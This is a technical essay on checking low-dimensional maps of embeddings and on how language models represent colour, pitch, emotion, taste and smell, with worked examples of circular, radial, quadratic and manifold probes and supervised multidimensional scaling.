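Researchers have proved that suitable versions of t-SNE show clusters that are sufficiently well separated in the original data. The proofs, as summarised in *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), require nearly equal distances within each cluster and much larger distances between clusters. Many real datasets don't meet these conditions. The converse is false, because a map can show clear clusters when the data has none.

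De Bodt and 20 co-authors, including one of UMAP's developers, compare maps to microscopes. They think a map should suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Maps have helped researchers notice duplicated samples, incorrect labels and a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. A published map also lets readers look for patterns that its authors missed. De Bodt and colleagues point out that cluster analysis attracts less criticism than maps do, although forcing every point into a group can distort the data even more.

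In a comparison of six methods, t-SNE preserved local neighbourhoods best across four datasets, while PCA and multidimensional scaling best preserved the overall arrangement. The PCA map of Wikipedia paragraphs was blurry because the first two components captured only 6.6% of the variance. For 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue grown in the laboratory, two methods designed for continuous data showed the cells' gradual development, but t-SNE and UMAP broke it into clusters.

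*InfoClus* helps readers form hypotheses from a map. It divides the map into groups and describes each one by the original attributes that most distinguish it from the whole dataset. For embeddings, these attributes could be labels that come with the inputs, such as a text's date or source.

### Checking a map

Rerunning the method with a different random seed, perplexity or number of neighbours shows which features of the map depend on those choices. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, and found that its stability varied greatly. On one dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed between runs. They suggest aligning the maps and taking the median position of each point. On average, the resulting map did about as well as a single map on standard measures of quality.

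A pattern that appears in every run can still reflect only noise in the sample. When Nylund and colleagues applied UMAP to a single Gaussian cloud, 1,000 runs gave almost the same map, with dense and sparse patches that came only from such noise. A better test is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened these false patterns with little effect on the quality of the maps. Larger changes generally preserved local neighbourhoods less well but improved several measures of the overall arrangement. The researchers also tried five ways of displaying the variation between maps, such as drawing an ellipse around each point's usual positions, but haven't yet tested which help people most.

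To measure how well a map preserves neighbourhoods, one can find each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the full space and in the map, then count how many appear in both lists. With 1,000 points, random placement would give an overlap of about 1.5%. Colouring the map by this overlap shows which regions are less reliable. Some errors are unavoidable, because Snoeck, Bergam and Verma proved in 2026 that any method with a fixed, small number of output dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods in almost all datasets.

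Saidi and colleagues look for continuous regions that a map has split. They connect neighbouring points in the full space and measure whether each link lies inside a well-connected group or forms a narrow bridge between groups. They then compute a distance that makes bridges longer. If two regions are far apart on the map but close by this distance, the gap between them is probably an artefact.

If an expected cluster is missing, the neighbour graph is worth checking first, because the cause may be the data, the settings or the drawing. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these causes by examining this graph, which consists of the weighted links that t-SNE or UMAP computes before placing any points. A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall is the share of all points with that label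 that it links to.

Suppose a point has links with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to points with its own label and 0.2 to a point with another label. Its precision is 0.8. If ten other points have its label, its recall is 0.2. Considering more neighbours usually raises recall and lowers precision, so comparing the two helps in choosing the perplexity or the number of neighbours. No drawing can recover the expected clusters from links that don't reflect them. When the links do reflect the clusters but the map doesn't show them, the problem lies in the drawing step. The method needs labels, and even good labels don't always correspond to clusters.

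The silhouette should be computed from the original embeddings, because one computed from the map has the same distortions as the map. Even a low silhouette can be meaningful, since noise in many dimensions makes all distances similar. In the example with 99 added dimensions, the silhouette was only 0.015 although the pairs were the same as before. Shuffling the cluster labels shows what value to expect by chance. The labels must not come from the same embeddings, because a clustering algorithm will find groups with a positive silhouette even in noise.

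One way to test whether the clusters in a map reflect clusters in the data is to draw random points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the embeddings and map them with the same settings. If the random points form equally clear clusters, the clusters in the embedding map are not evidence of clusters in the data. Another option is to shuffle each coordinate separately among the inputs, but this is a weaker test because it also removes the correlations between coordinates.

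A random walk with the same number of steps is a useful comparison for a PCA map of a sequence, because it is smooth but has no other structure. Shuffling the order of the items doesn't test the map, because PCA doesn't use the order and every point stays where it was. The distance between the ends in the full space can distinguish a ring from a horseshoe whose tips have curved towards each other. If the months form a ring, December should be about as close to January as January is to February.

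## Colour, pitch, emotion and taste as curves in embeddings

The months form a ring because the calendar repeats, and some sensory qualities repeat too. Hue returns to red after violet, and a note sounds in some ways the same an octave higher. Psychologists worked out such shapes from people's judgements long before anyone looked for them in embeddings, so researchers can compare a model's shapes with human ones.

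### From judgements to shapes

A map of a sense starts with a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli. Ekman's participants simply rated how alike two colours looked. Researchers can also count how often people mistake one stimulus for another. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, turn these counts into a similarity with the formula

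s = √(p(x→y) × p(y→x) / (p(x→x) × p(y→y)))

where p(x→y) is the share of trials on which people identify x as y. If people recognise each of two flavours 80% of the time and take it for the other one 20% of the time, s = √(0.2 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.8)) = 0.25.

A third method has people drag the stimuli around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they seem. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people do this for 100 photographs and for captions of the same photographs. The two sets of distances, averaged over participants, had a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between individual arrangements averaged only 0.16. Maps of human judgements usually show an average over people, which can be much more regular than any one person's judgements.

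Multidimensional scaling then looks for positions y that minimise the stress,

Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

where dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of stimuli i and j. Three stimuli that all differ by 1 fit perfectly in a plane, as the corners of a triangle. On a line, the best positions are 0, 2/3 and 4/3, and the stress is 1/3. Researchers typically add dimensions until the stress stops falling much, and many use a version that fits only the rank order of the dissimilarities.

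Ekman's colours need two dimensions and form the colour wheel. Musical tones need three because of the octave, which is 12 semitones and doubles the frequency. They form a spiral, which we can imitate by placing the tone p semitones above the lowest one at

(cos(30p°), sin(30p°), p/12)

Tones an octave apart are then 1 apart, while tones half an octave apart are √(4 + 0.25) = 2.06 apart. A straight line can't reproduce these distances, because the tone half an octave up would lie between the two tones an octave apart, and so would be closer to each of them than they are to each other.

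Emotion words lie on a plane with one axis for pleasantness (valence) and one for arousal. "Tense" is unpleasant and aroused, and "satisfied" is pleasant and calm. The psychologist James Russell arranged such words in a circle in 1980. Both axes have a meaning of their own, unlike the axes of the colour wheel, so a straight direction for pleasantness makes sense.

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected that people's similarity judgments break the rules of distance. A distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. The distance from A to C also can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Yet Jamaica resembles Cuba in its geography and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Scaling hides the asymmetry because researchers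 average the two directions beforehand or, as in the formula above, multiply them. Tversky's objection probably matters less for colour patches and tones than for countries, which people can compare in many ways.

### What a line does to a circle

In the toy colour space, hue lies on a circle in the second and third coordinates, (cos h, sin h). Suppose someone ignores this and fits an ordinary linear regression that predicts the hue angle, counted from 0 to 360 degrees starting at red. In radians, the angle has a variance of π²/3. Its covariance with sin h is −1 and its covariance with cos h is 0. Since sin h has a variance of 1/2, the best prediction is

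π − 2 sin h

This prediction has a variance of 4 × 1/2 = 2, so R² = 2 / (π²/3) = 6/π², or about 0.61.

| True hue | Predicted hue |
|---|---|
| 0° (red) | 180° |
| 90° | 65° |
| 180° | 180° |
| 270° | 295° |
| 359° (almost red) | 182° |

The regression can't distinguish red from the opposite hue, despite its respectable-looking R² of 0.61. Its axis is also arbitrary, because it depends on where the hue scale jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. With the zero at red, the axis points along (0, 0, −1, 0). Moving the zero to 90 degrees rotates the axis a quarter turn to (0, 1, 0, 0), and moving it to 180 degrees reverses the original axis. The embeddings and R² stay the same in each case.

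Many of the usual checks would miss this problem, because the probe beats shuffled labels, works on held-out swatches and gives the same direction on a fresh sample. Moving the zero point and refitting the probe reveals the problem.

A probe for warm against cool colours does even better, with a perfect score, because a straight cut can separate any half of the hue circle from the other half. If warm means within 90 degrees of orange (hue 30 degrees), the probe's direction is (0, 0.87, 0.5, 0). The score shows that the embedding contains information about hue. But the direction depends on where someone drew the boundary between warm and cool, so it is an artefact of the labels and not the model's own axis of hue.

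In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) trained such a probe on language models' embeddings of colour descriptions. Hues from 330 degrees through red to 90 counted as warm, and those from 90 to 270 as cool. The best accuracy was 96.7%, at layer 6 of Mistral-7B. But the arrangement of the same embeddings only weakly matched the way colours look.

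Real loops often bend through extra dimensions, which makes the regression on hue angle look even better. If the embedding also contains cos 2h and sin 2h, the best R² rises from 0.61 to 0.76. It reaches 0.83 with three waves and 0.94 with ten, because the nth wave adds 6/(π²n²). The axis still depends on which hue is set to zero. Karkada and colleagues derived a general version of this result, in which the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. They confirmed it for the years of history in word embeddings. Years have a real beginning and end, so predicting them with a line doesn't involve the same arbitrary choice.

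### Colour words and sensory ratings

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made one of the earlier comparisons between language models and colour vision. They used CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look. Its three axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. In an existing dataset, 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. Abdou and colleagues took the 18 most common names and compared their positions in CIELAB with their embeddings in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

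They ranked the pairs of names by similarity in each space and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. At the best layer, BERT reached 0.26 when the names appeared in ordinary sentences, and RoBERTa reached 0.33 when they appeared alone. fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed embedding, reached 0.23, and vectors built from word co-occurrence reached 0.11 to 0.17. The two spaces matched better for warm colours than for cool ones.

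Their second test looks much stronger. A linear map from embeddings to CIELAB reached a selectivity of up to 0.78 in explained variance, with shuffled chip coordinates as the control. But the co-occurrence vectors reached 0.70 to 0.72, perhaps because of how the chips were embedded. Each chip's embedding was the average of the embeddings of the names people gave it, so a chip that 40 people called green and 11 called blue got 40/51 of the "green" vector plus 11/51 of the "blue" vector. A linear map can recover these shares from almost any 18 vectors in a large space, even random ones, and the shares alone carry a lot of information about the colour. A control that gave each name a random vector would test for this, unlike one that shuffles the chips' coordinates.

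Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of stimuli described in text, rather than using embeddings. Their prompt included three rated examples, and they averaged ten ratings for each pair of stimuli. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends similarity judgements as a way to study how a model represents things when nobody outside the company can inspect its internals.

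| Sense | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The correlation for consonants understates how well the models matched human judgements, since two halves of the human ratings correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The consonant and pitch datasets were new, so the models could not have memorised them, whereas Ekman's colour ratings had been in print for decades. GPT-4 may have been trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste.

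Multidimensional scaling of the ratings produced a colour wheel and a pitch spiral. Before making the spiral, Marjieh and colleagues replaced each rating with the average over all pairs of tones separated by the same interval. Averaging this way means similarity depends only on the interval, which by itself makes circles and waves more likely. Average similarity also jumped at exactly 12 semitones, as it does for people, which is better evidence than the spiral.

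### Shapes that come and go across layers

Ratings don't show where in a model such a shape arises. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) looked for it layer by layer in LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. They used the 14 colours, 25 tones and 10 flavours from Marjieh and colleagues' collection, and added emotion words.

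Singh and Chopra put each stimulus into a short prompt. The colour prompt was "The description of color given as" followed by a hex colour code such as #9B081A. The pitch prompt gave a frequency in hertz, and the others named a flavour or an emotion. They took the last token's embedding at every layer and computed the cosine dissimilarity (1 − cosine similarity) between each pair of stimuli. They then used multidimensional scaling to map the stimuli from these values.

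They compared each layer with the human data in two ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the rank correlation between the model's dissimilarities and the human ones. Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects the model's map to fit the human map and scores the fit from 0 to 1.

Cosine dissimilarity isn't a true distance. For three embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two, but the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. For embeddings of length one, cosine dissimilarity equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so it exaggerates large distances. This can distort the map but not the rank correlation, because squaring keeps distances in the same order.

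For colour, the match with human perception was weak in the first layers, peaked in the early-to-middle ones and then declined. At LLaMA-3-8B's best-matching layer, the colours formed a clear wheel. In Qwen-3-4B, the match recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again. The structure for emotion also formed in the middle layers but stayed fairly stable afterwards. Tones formed a smooth arc in the middle layers, which later layers deformed. The structure for taste appeared early and degraded quickly.

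Singh and Chopra graph the scores but don't state the peak values. They checked the maps with Isomap, a method that measures distances along the data, and resampled the stimuli 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Resampling with replacement often picks the same stimulus twice, and the two copies have a dissimilarity of 0 in both datasets. With 14 colours, about 7% of pairs would be copies, which raises the correlation unless the analysis leaves them out. Choosing the layer that best matches the human data also somewhat inflates the peak score.

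Taste scored well on the Procrustes fit but poorly on the rank correlation. Singh and Chopra take this to mean that the models capture the overall arrangement of flavours but not the finer relations between pairs. The two scores also have different chance levels. Unrelated dissimilarities have an average rank correlation of 0, but two random maps of ten points, scaled to the same overall size, would have an average Procrustes score of about 0.38. For maps of 25 points, the average would be 0.23. A high Procrustes score is therefore least impressive for taste, which has the fewest stimuli. The wording may also have helped, since three of the ten flavours are mixtures such as "Quinine-Sugar". A mixture's last token can be the same as plain sugar's, and Singh and Chopra took the embedding from the last token.

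Singh and Chopra derived the human data for emotion from ratings of individual words rather than from similarity judgements. They took ratings of each word's pleasantness, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) and computed the cosine dissimilarities between words. Unless the ratings are centred first, this measure treats a word rated 2 on all three scales as identical to one rated 8 on all three. Goodfire's *stories in space* examines emotion over time by following the path of a language model's embeddings as the model processes short stories.

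The arc for pitch is weaker evidence than the colour wheel. PCA and multidimensional scaling bend almost any ordered sequence into an arch, so a model that only put the frequencies in numerical order could produce one. The human spiral also captures the similarity between tones an octave apart, which an arc doesn't show. Checking whether dissimilarity drops at 12 semitones would test for this similarity directly.

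### Could the hex codes draw the circle?

A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as three two-digit numbers, each from 00 to FF. Similar colours therefore tend to have similar codes.

| Colour | Code | Two-digit numbers that differ from red's |
|---|---|---|
| Red | FF 00 00 | 0 |
| Yellow | FF FF 00 | 1 |
| Green | 00 FF 00 | 2 |
| Cyan | 00 FF FF | 3 |
| Blue | 00 00 FF | 2 |
| Magenta | FF 00 FF | 1 |

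The same pattern holds from any starting colour. Neighbours differ in one number, colours two steps apart in two, and opposites in all three. Scaling these counts produces a ring in the order of the colour wheel, so a model could reproduce the wheel just by comparing characters. Matching characters are a less reliable guide to similarity in the codes of duller colours. For example, 7F and 80 are consecutive numbers but share no digits.

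The rise across layers doesn't rule this out. The last token may contain only the end of the code, in which case the model needs several layers to bring in the rest, and similarity between whole codes would also grow at first. When Singh and Chopra had models complete the prompts, the completions for #9B081A included "dark red" and "maroon", so the models can translate codes into colours, although one completion gave a lightness of 12.7% and the usual formula gives 32%. But this doesn't show that the colour names, rather than the characters in the codes, produced the circle at the best layer. Singh and Chopra didn't control for the similarity of the codes. One way to do so would be to measure how different the codes are as text, and test whether the embeddings match human judgements better than that measure does.

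Written form can shape embeddings. According to a summary on OpenTrain, a study of numbers in six language models found extra distance between numbers on either side of 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. The effect was absent at other points and for temperatures, where the words "hot" and "cold" mark a boundary but the number of digits doesn't change.

Loyola and colleagues used words instead of colour codes. Their two main datasets contain 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,364 more creative ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". They tested five language models and one model that also takes images, and averaged the embeddings of all tokens because the last token gave unstable results. That instability is a reason for caution about Singh and Chopra's layer profiles, which depend on the last token.

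They measured the match with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities and gives values near 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they agree. With samples of 122 plain English descriptions, the scores for the five language models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and were 0.08 to 0.17 at the final layer. In three of the models, the peak was at layer 0, before the model had processed the words. These results don't fit a colour wheel that forms gradually in the middle layers.

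The match depended heavily on basic colour words. It peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contained one, such as "bright red", and at 0.07 to 0.10 for those that didn't, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues conclude that basic colour words anchor the perceptual structure. Shared wording is a simpler cause that may also contribute, since two descriptions that both contain "green" share a token as well as a colour. The hex codes could similarly affect Singh and Chopra's result.

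Colour probes tended to work best at early layers, where the match with CIELAB was closer, but the link between probe accuracy and that match was weak. Of 120 correlations between geometric measures and probe accuracy, 12.5% were significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

### Symmetry in word co-occurrence

If a language model's colour or calendar structure doesn't come from the senses, it has to come from text. Karkada and colleagues showed how it could. The word embeddings they analysed depend only on how often two words occur together compared with chance, which is approximately

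log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding both words close together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. If "December" and "January" occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the value is log 4 = 1.39.

If this value depends only on how far apart two words are on some scale, such as the calendar, then moving both words along the scale by the same amount doesn't change it. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. They proved that the principal components of the embeddings are then waves along the scale, for the same reason that smooth data produce circles in PCA. For months and years, the value fell off roughly exponentially with distance. With exponential decay, the second wave has at least a quarter of the variance of the first, so the loop isn't a flat circle.

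The theory also explains why the months still form a circle when their co-occurrences with each other are removed. This removal changes only 144 of the 625 million entries in the co-occurrence table. In the model, each seasonal word is associated with a time of year, and how often two such words occur together depends only on the gap between their times. In a test that combined the months with a few other words, strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

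Geography follows the same pattern. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts that the leading components change slowly from one side of the country to the other, and they did in word embeddings, text embeddings and a large language model.

Large language models can also use context, which the theory leaves out. When the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Context could similarly show that "orange" or "olive" means a colour, which would be one reason for a colour shape to improve with depth.

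Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as a further example but did not measure it. Colour names may fit the assumption less well than months do, because red and green are far apart on the wheel but occur together in writing about traffic lights and Christmas. Abdou and colleagues found a weak match for their co-occurrence vectors, which is consistent with this. The symmetry is therefore a well-supported explanation for the calendar but, so far, a plausible one for colour.

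### Images and smells

Text seems to convey colour poorly compared with other properties. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared language models' representations of objects with the dimensions behind people's similarity judgements. The models' representations captured categories such as animals and food well, and colour worst of all. Models that take images might do better.

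Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, tested this with 360 photographs of rocks. They had image-and-text models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, scaled the ratings into eight dimensions, and rotated the result to match eight dimensions from human judgements. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimensions was 0.93 for lightness and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for hue (for these rocks, a line from red to green). When they scaled the ratings into ten dimensions before the matching, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The ratings therefore contained hue, but the eight-dimensional scaling captured little of it, much as a two-component PCA map hides the hue circle in the toy space.

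Another of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 0.75 for hue with eight dimensions. Distances between the embeddings of a CLIP model, which learns by matching images with captions, gave only 0.09. CLIP did much better in a study of colour similarity by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, coming closest to human judgements among the sixteen networks they compared, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). The results need not conflict, because rocks vary in many ways other than hue, and a property with little variance has little effect on distances.

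*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) used a vocabulary of 100 words to test colour naming in 162 models that learn by matching images with text. Many of the models placed colours further from the human consensus than individual people usually do, and the choice of training data made a large difference.

Sanders and colleagues also used the maps to predict how people sorted rocks into ten categories. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted the sorting better than the map from human similarity ratings. The human map may have done worse because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which made the ratings noisy, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models perceive rocks more accurately.

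Human judgements of how complex mixtures smell are scarce, so Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, used text from a language model instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B describe the smell of about 1,200 foods and drinks, and used its embeddings of the descriptions to measure how similar two smells are. They then tried to predict these similarities from lists of the molecules in each food or drink.

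The method learns a vector for each of about 8,500 molecules and represents a food by the average of its molecules' vectors. This lets it compare foods that have no molecules in common. If one food contains only a molecule at (1, 0) and another only a molecule at (0.8, 0.6), their overlap is zero but their cosine similarity is 0.8. On foods not used in training, predicted similarities correlated with target similarities at 0.545, compared with 0.292 for simple overlap. For pairs with no shared molecules, the method's correlation was still 0.432.

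These figures measure agreement with a language model's descriptions, not with human judgements of smell. The learned molecule vectors also have some independent support, because they partly matched a database of people's descriptions of how single molecules smell, although the training had used no labels for single molecules.

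## Fitting a curve when a straight line fails

The regression on the hue angle failed because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. The simplest repair is to predict the cosine and sine of the angle instead, since neither jumps. In the toy colour space, with embeddings (3t, cos h, sin h, 0.5L), a regression with weights (0, 1, 0, 0) predicts cos h without error, and another with weights (0, 0, 1, 0) does the same for sin h. For the swatch (3, 0, 1, −1), they predict a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so the hue is 90 degrees.

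This pair of regressions is a circular probe. Unlike the regression on the angle, it doesn't depend on which hue counts as zero. Since

cos(h − a) = cos a cos h + sin a sin h

moving the zero by an angle a rotates the two weight vectors within the hue plane, but the plane and the errors stay the same. A ridge penalty does little harm here. With λ = 1, it shrinks both predictions to a third of their proper size, and the angle they give is still exact. The error should be the shorter way round the circle, so a prediction of 359 degrees for a hue of 1 degree is wrong by 2 degrees, not 358.

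### Grey swatches

We can add grey swatches, which have no hue and lie at the centre of the circle, and assume that their texture and lightness vary just as those of the coloured swatches do. The average coloured swatch also lies at the centre, because opposite hues cancel. The difference between the coloured and grey means is therefore zero, and so are LDA's weights. Logistic regression, trained on equal numbers of each, assigns every swatch a 0.5 probability of being coloured. Every direction has an AUROC of 0.5, because for each hue that scores above the greys, the opposite hue scores equally far below them.

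Accuracy can hide this failure. A straight cut just beside the centre leaves all the greys and half the colours on one side, so it classifies 75% of the swatches correctly.

The squared distance from the centre of the hue circle, x₂² + x₃², separates the two groups perfectly, because it equals cos² h + sin² h = 1 for every coloured swatch and 0 for every grey one. A probe that uses distance from a centre is called a radial probe. This one has to measure distance within the hue plane. The squared distance over all four coordinates also includes 9t², which has a standard deviation of 12.7 if texture is Gaussian, large enough to hide the difference of 1 between coloured and grey swatches.

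If nobody knows which plane to use, a quadratic probe can look for it. It gives an ordinary linear probe the squares and products of the coordinates as extra inputs, so the score becomes

x · Ax + w · x + b

where A is a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of A with large positive or negative eigenvalues are the directions whose squares matter. For the grey swatches, these are the second and third coordinates. An embedding of 3,072 numbers has 4.7 million squares and products, so people usually reduce it with PCA first, at the risk of discarding the plane they need.

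### A hidden feature in a puzzle network

One example of such a search comes from a small text classifier built as a puzzle for people learning interpretability. The network detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food, each with over 95% accuracy. The puzzle concerns a hidden layer with 64 numbers. Linear probes on this layer had AUROCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties but only 0.49 for the eighth, whether the text mentions a country. The network's later layers could recover that property, so this layer had to contain the information.

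| Score | AUROC for country |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.49 |
| Small neural network | 0.99 |
| Length of the embedding (shorter means country) | 0.79 |
| Quadratic probe on eight principal components | 0.97 |
| Squared score on the food direction | 0.98 |

The country label did not match the XOR, AND or OR of any two other properties. The length of the embedding partly predicted the label, so distance from a centre seemed to matter, but not equally in all directions. In the quadratic probe, one eigenvalue was more than three times as large as any other, and its eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for food.

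The network uses one direction for two unrelated properties. Suppose texts about food score 3 on it, or 1 if they also mention a country, and other texts score −3, or −1 if they mention a country. The sign shows whether a text is about food, and the absolute value shows whether it mentions a country. The average score is 0 both with and without a country, so a linear probe for country finds nothing. Chance-level accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is missing, and comparing it with a small non-linear probe is an easy first check.

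### Letting the probe choose its targets

A circular probe works for hue because we know the cosine and sine are the right functions to predict. For a concept such as a song's release year, the right functions are less obvious. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced the Manifold Probe, which learns these functions from the data.

The method assumes that an embedding is a sum

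x = φ(z) + η

where z is the value of the concept, φ(z) is its position on the manifold, and η contains everything else. It also assumes that z and η are independent. The first stage looks for a function f of the concept and a linear score that predicts it, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. Setting f to 0 everywhere would make the whole expression zero, so the method requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After finding the best function, it finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

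The second stage finds the vector that encodes each function. This is a regression of the embedding on f, and its solution is the average of f(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the mean embedding. The weights w are a reading direction, and this vector u is the matching writing direction. The estimated manifold is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

In the toy space, the functions of hue that a linear score predicts best are √2 cos h and √2 sin h, each with an R² of 1. The factor of √2 gives each function a variance of 1. Any function of hue uncorrelated with both, such as cos 2h, has an R² of 0. The average of the embedding multiplied by √2 cos h is (0, 0.71, 0, 0), and the average for √2 sin h is (0, 0, 0.71, 0). Multiplying each average by its function and adding the results gives (0, cos h, sin h, 0), the hue circle at its correct size.

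The first stage has an exact solution. Write f as a weighted sum of simple basis functions, with weights β. Let row i of the matrix G contain the centred values of these functions at zᵢ, and row i of X the centred embedding. For any given f, the best w is an ordinary ridge regression, whose predictions come from multiplying the target values by

A = X(XᵀX + λ₁I)⁻¹Xᵀ

What remains is a problem in β alone:

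[Gᵀ(I − A)G + λ₂R] β = ν (GᵀG/n) β

Here n is the number of examples, and the matrix R expresses the bending penalty in terms of β. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues ν give the best-predicted functions. Without penalties, ν/n is 1 − R². In practice, Modell alternates between two regressions, one predicting the current f from the embeddings and the other fitting a smooth function of z to those predictions. This reaches the same solution and chooses the penalties automatically as it runs.

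Modell applied the probe to the language model Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Each input was a name, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", represented by the embedding of its last token. Modell used half of each dataset for training and half for testing. At every layer, the best-predicted function of time was almost the year itself, so an ordinary regression had already found it. But the best-predicted function of location had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude.

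Functions from this method can be hard to name, because any rotation of them describes the same manifold. Modell rotated the first five functions of time at layer 16 to make each one close to zero for most years. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² from 0.34 to 0.44. Many of the 32 rotated functions of location picked out individual US states.

The steering test used 1,400 works from the test set, 200 per decade. Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the embedding of each title's last token, for 70 target years at each of 32 layers, and measured the probability that the model gave a release year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's real decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model answered with a year almost as often as without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

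This shows that the vectors φ(z) affect the dates the model gives. But a multiplier of 100 moves the embedding far outside the estimated curve, so the experiment tests the directions from the centre to points on the curve, not movement along it. The independence assumption can also fail. If the share of films in the dataset rises over time, the estimated manifold for years will include some of the difference between films and books, just as the rough light swatches mixed texture into lightness.

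### Testing candidate shapes

In supervised multidimensional scaling, by contrast, the user proposes a shape and the method measures how well it fits. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) defines each shape by the distance it implies between two labels. If labels run from 0 to 1 and two of them differ by δ, the candidate shapes include the following.

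| Shape | Distance | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method looks for a linear map W that reproduces these distances d, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

Solving this exactly is slow. The method instead applies classical multidimensional scaling to the ideal distances, which gives each label a position, and then uses ridge regression to predict those positions from the embeddings. For a circle, the positions are the cosine and sine of the angle, so the result is a circular probe. The score is the stress on held-out examples,

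S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

which is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if W sends every input to the same point.

Tiblias and colleagues tested several language models on short questions about time, typically giving three people's birthdays and asking who was born first. The models' representations of dates fitted a circle best, and those of durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, although the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically. When the question was instead who was born in spring, the representations of the same dates at the end of the prompt formed clusters, so the arrangement depends on the task as well as the concept.

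The best shape often won by a small margin. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the stress was about 0.10 for a circle, 0.12 for a semicircle and 0.16 for a line. Ordinary cross-validation usually couldn't separate the best shape from the next two or three. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times and found that the best shape differed significantly from the others on every task but one. But the resamples all come from the same data, and the researcher decides how many to draw, so a small p-value shows that the ranking is stable, not that the winning shape is correct.

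The exception was a question about warm and cold months, which has only two possible labels. Two labels have only one distance between them, so nearly every shape fits equally well. The method also can't find a shape unless someone proposes it first.

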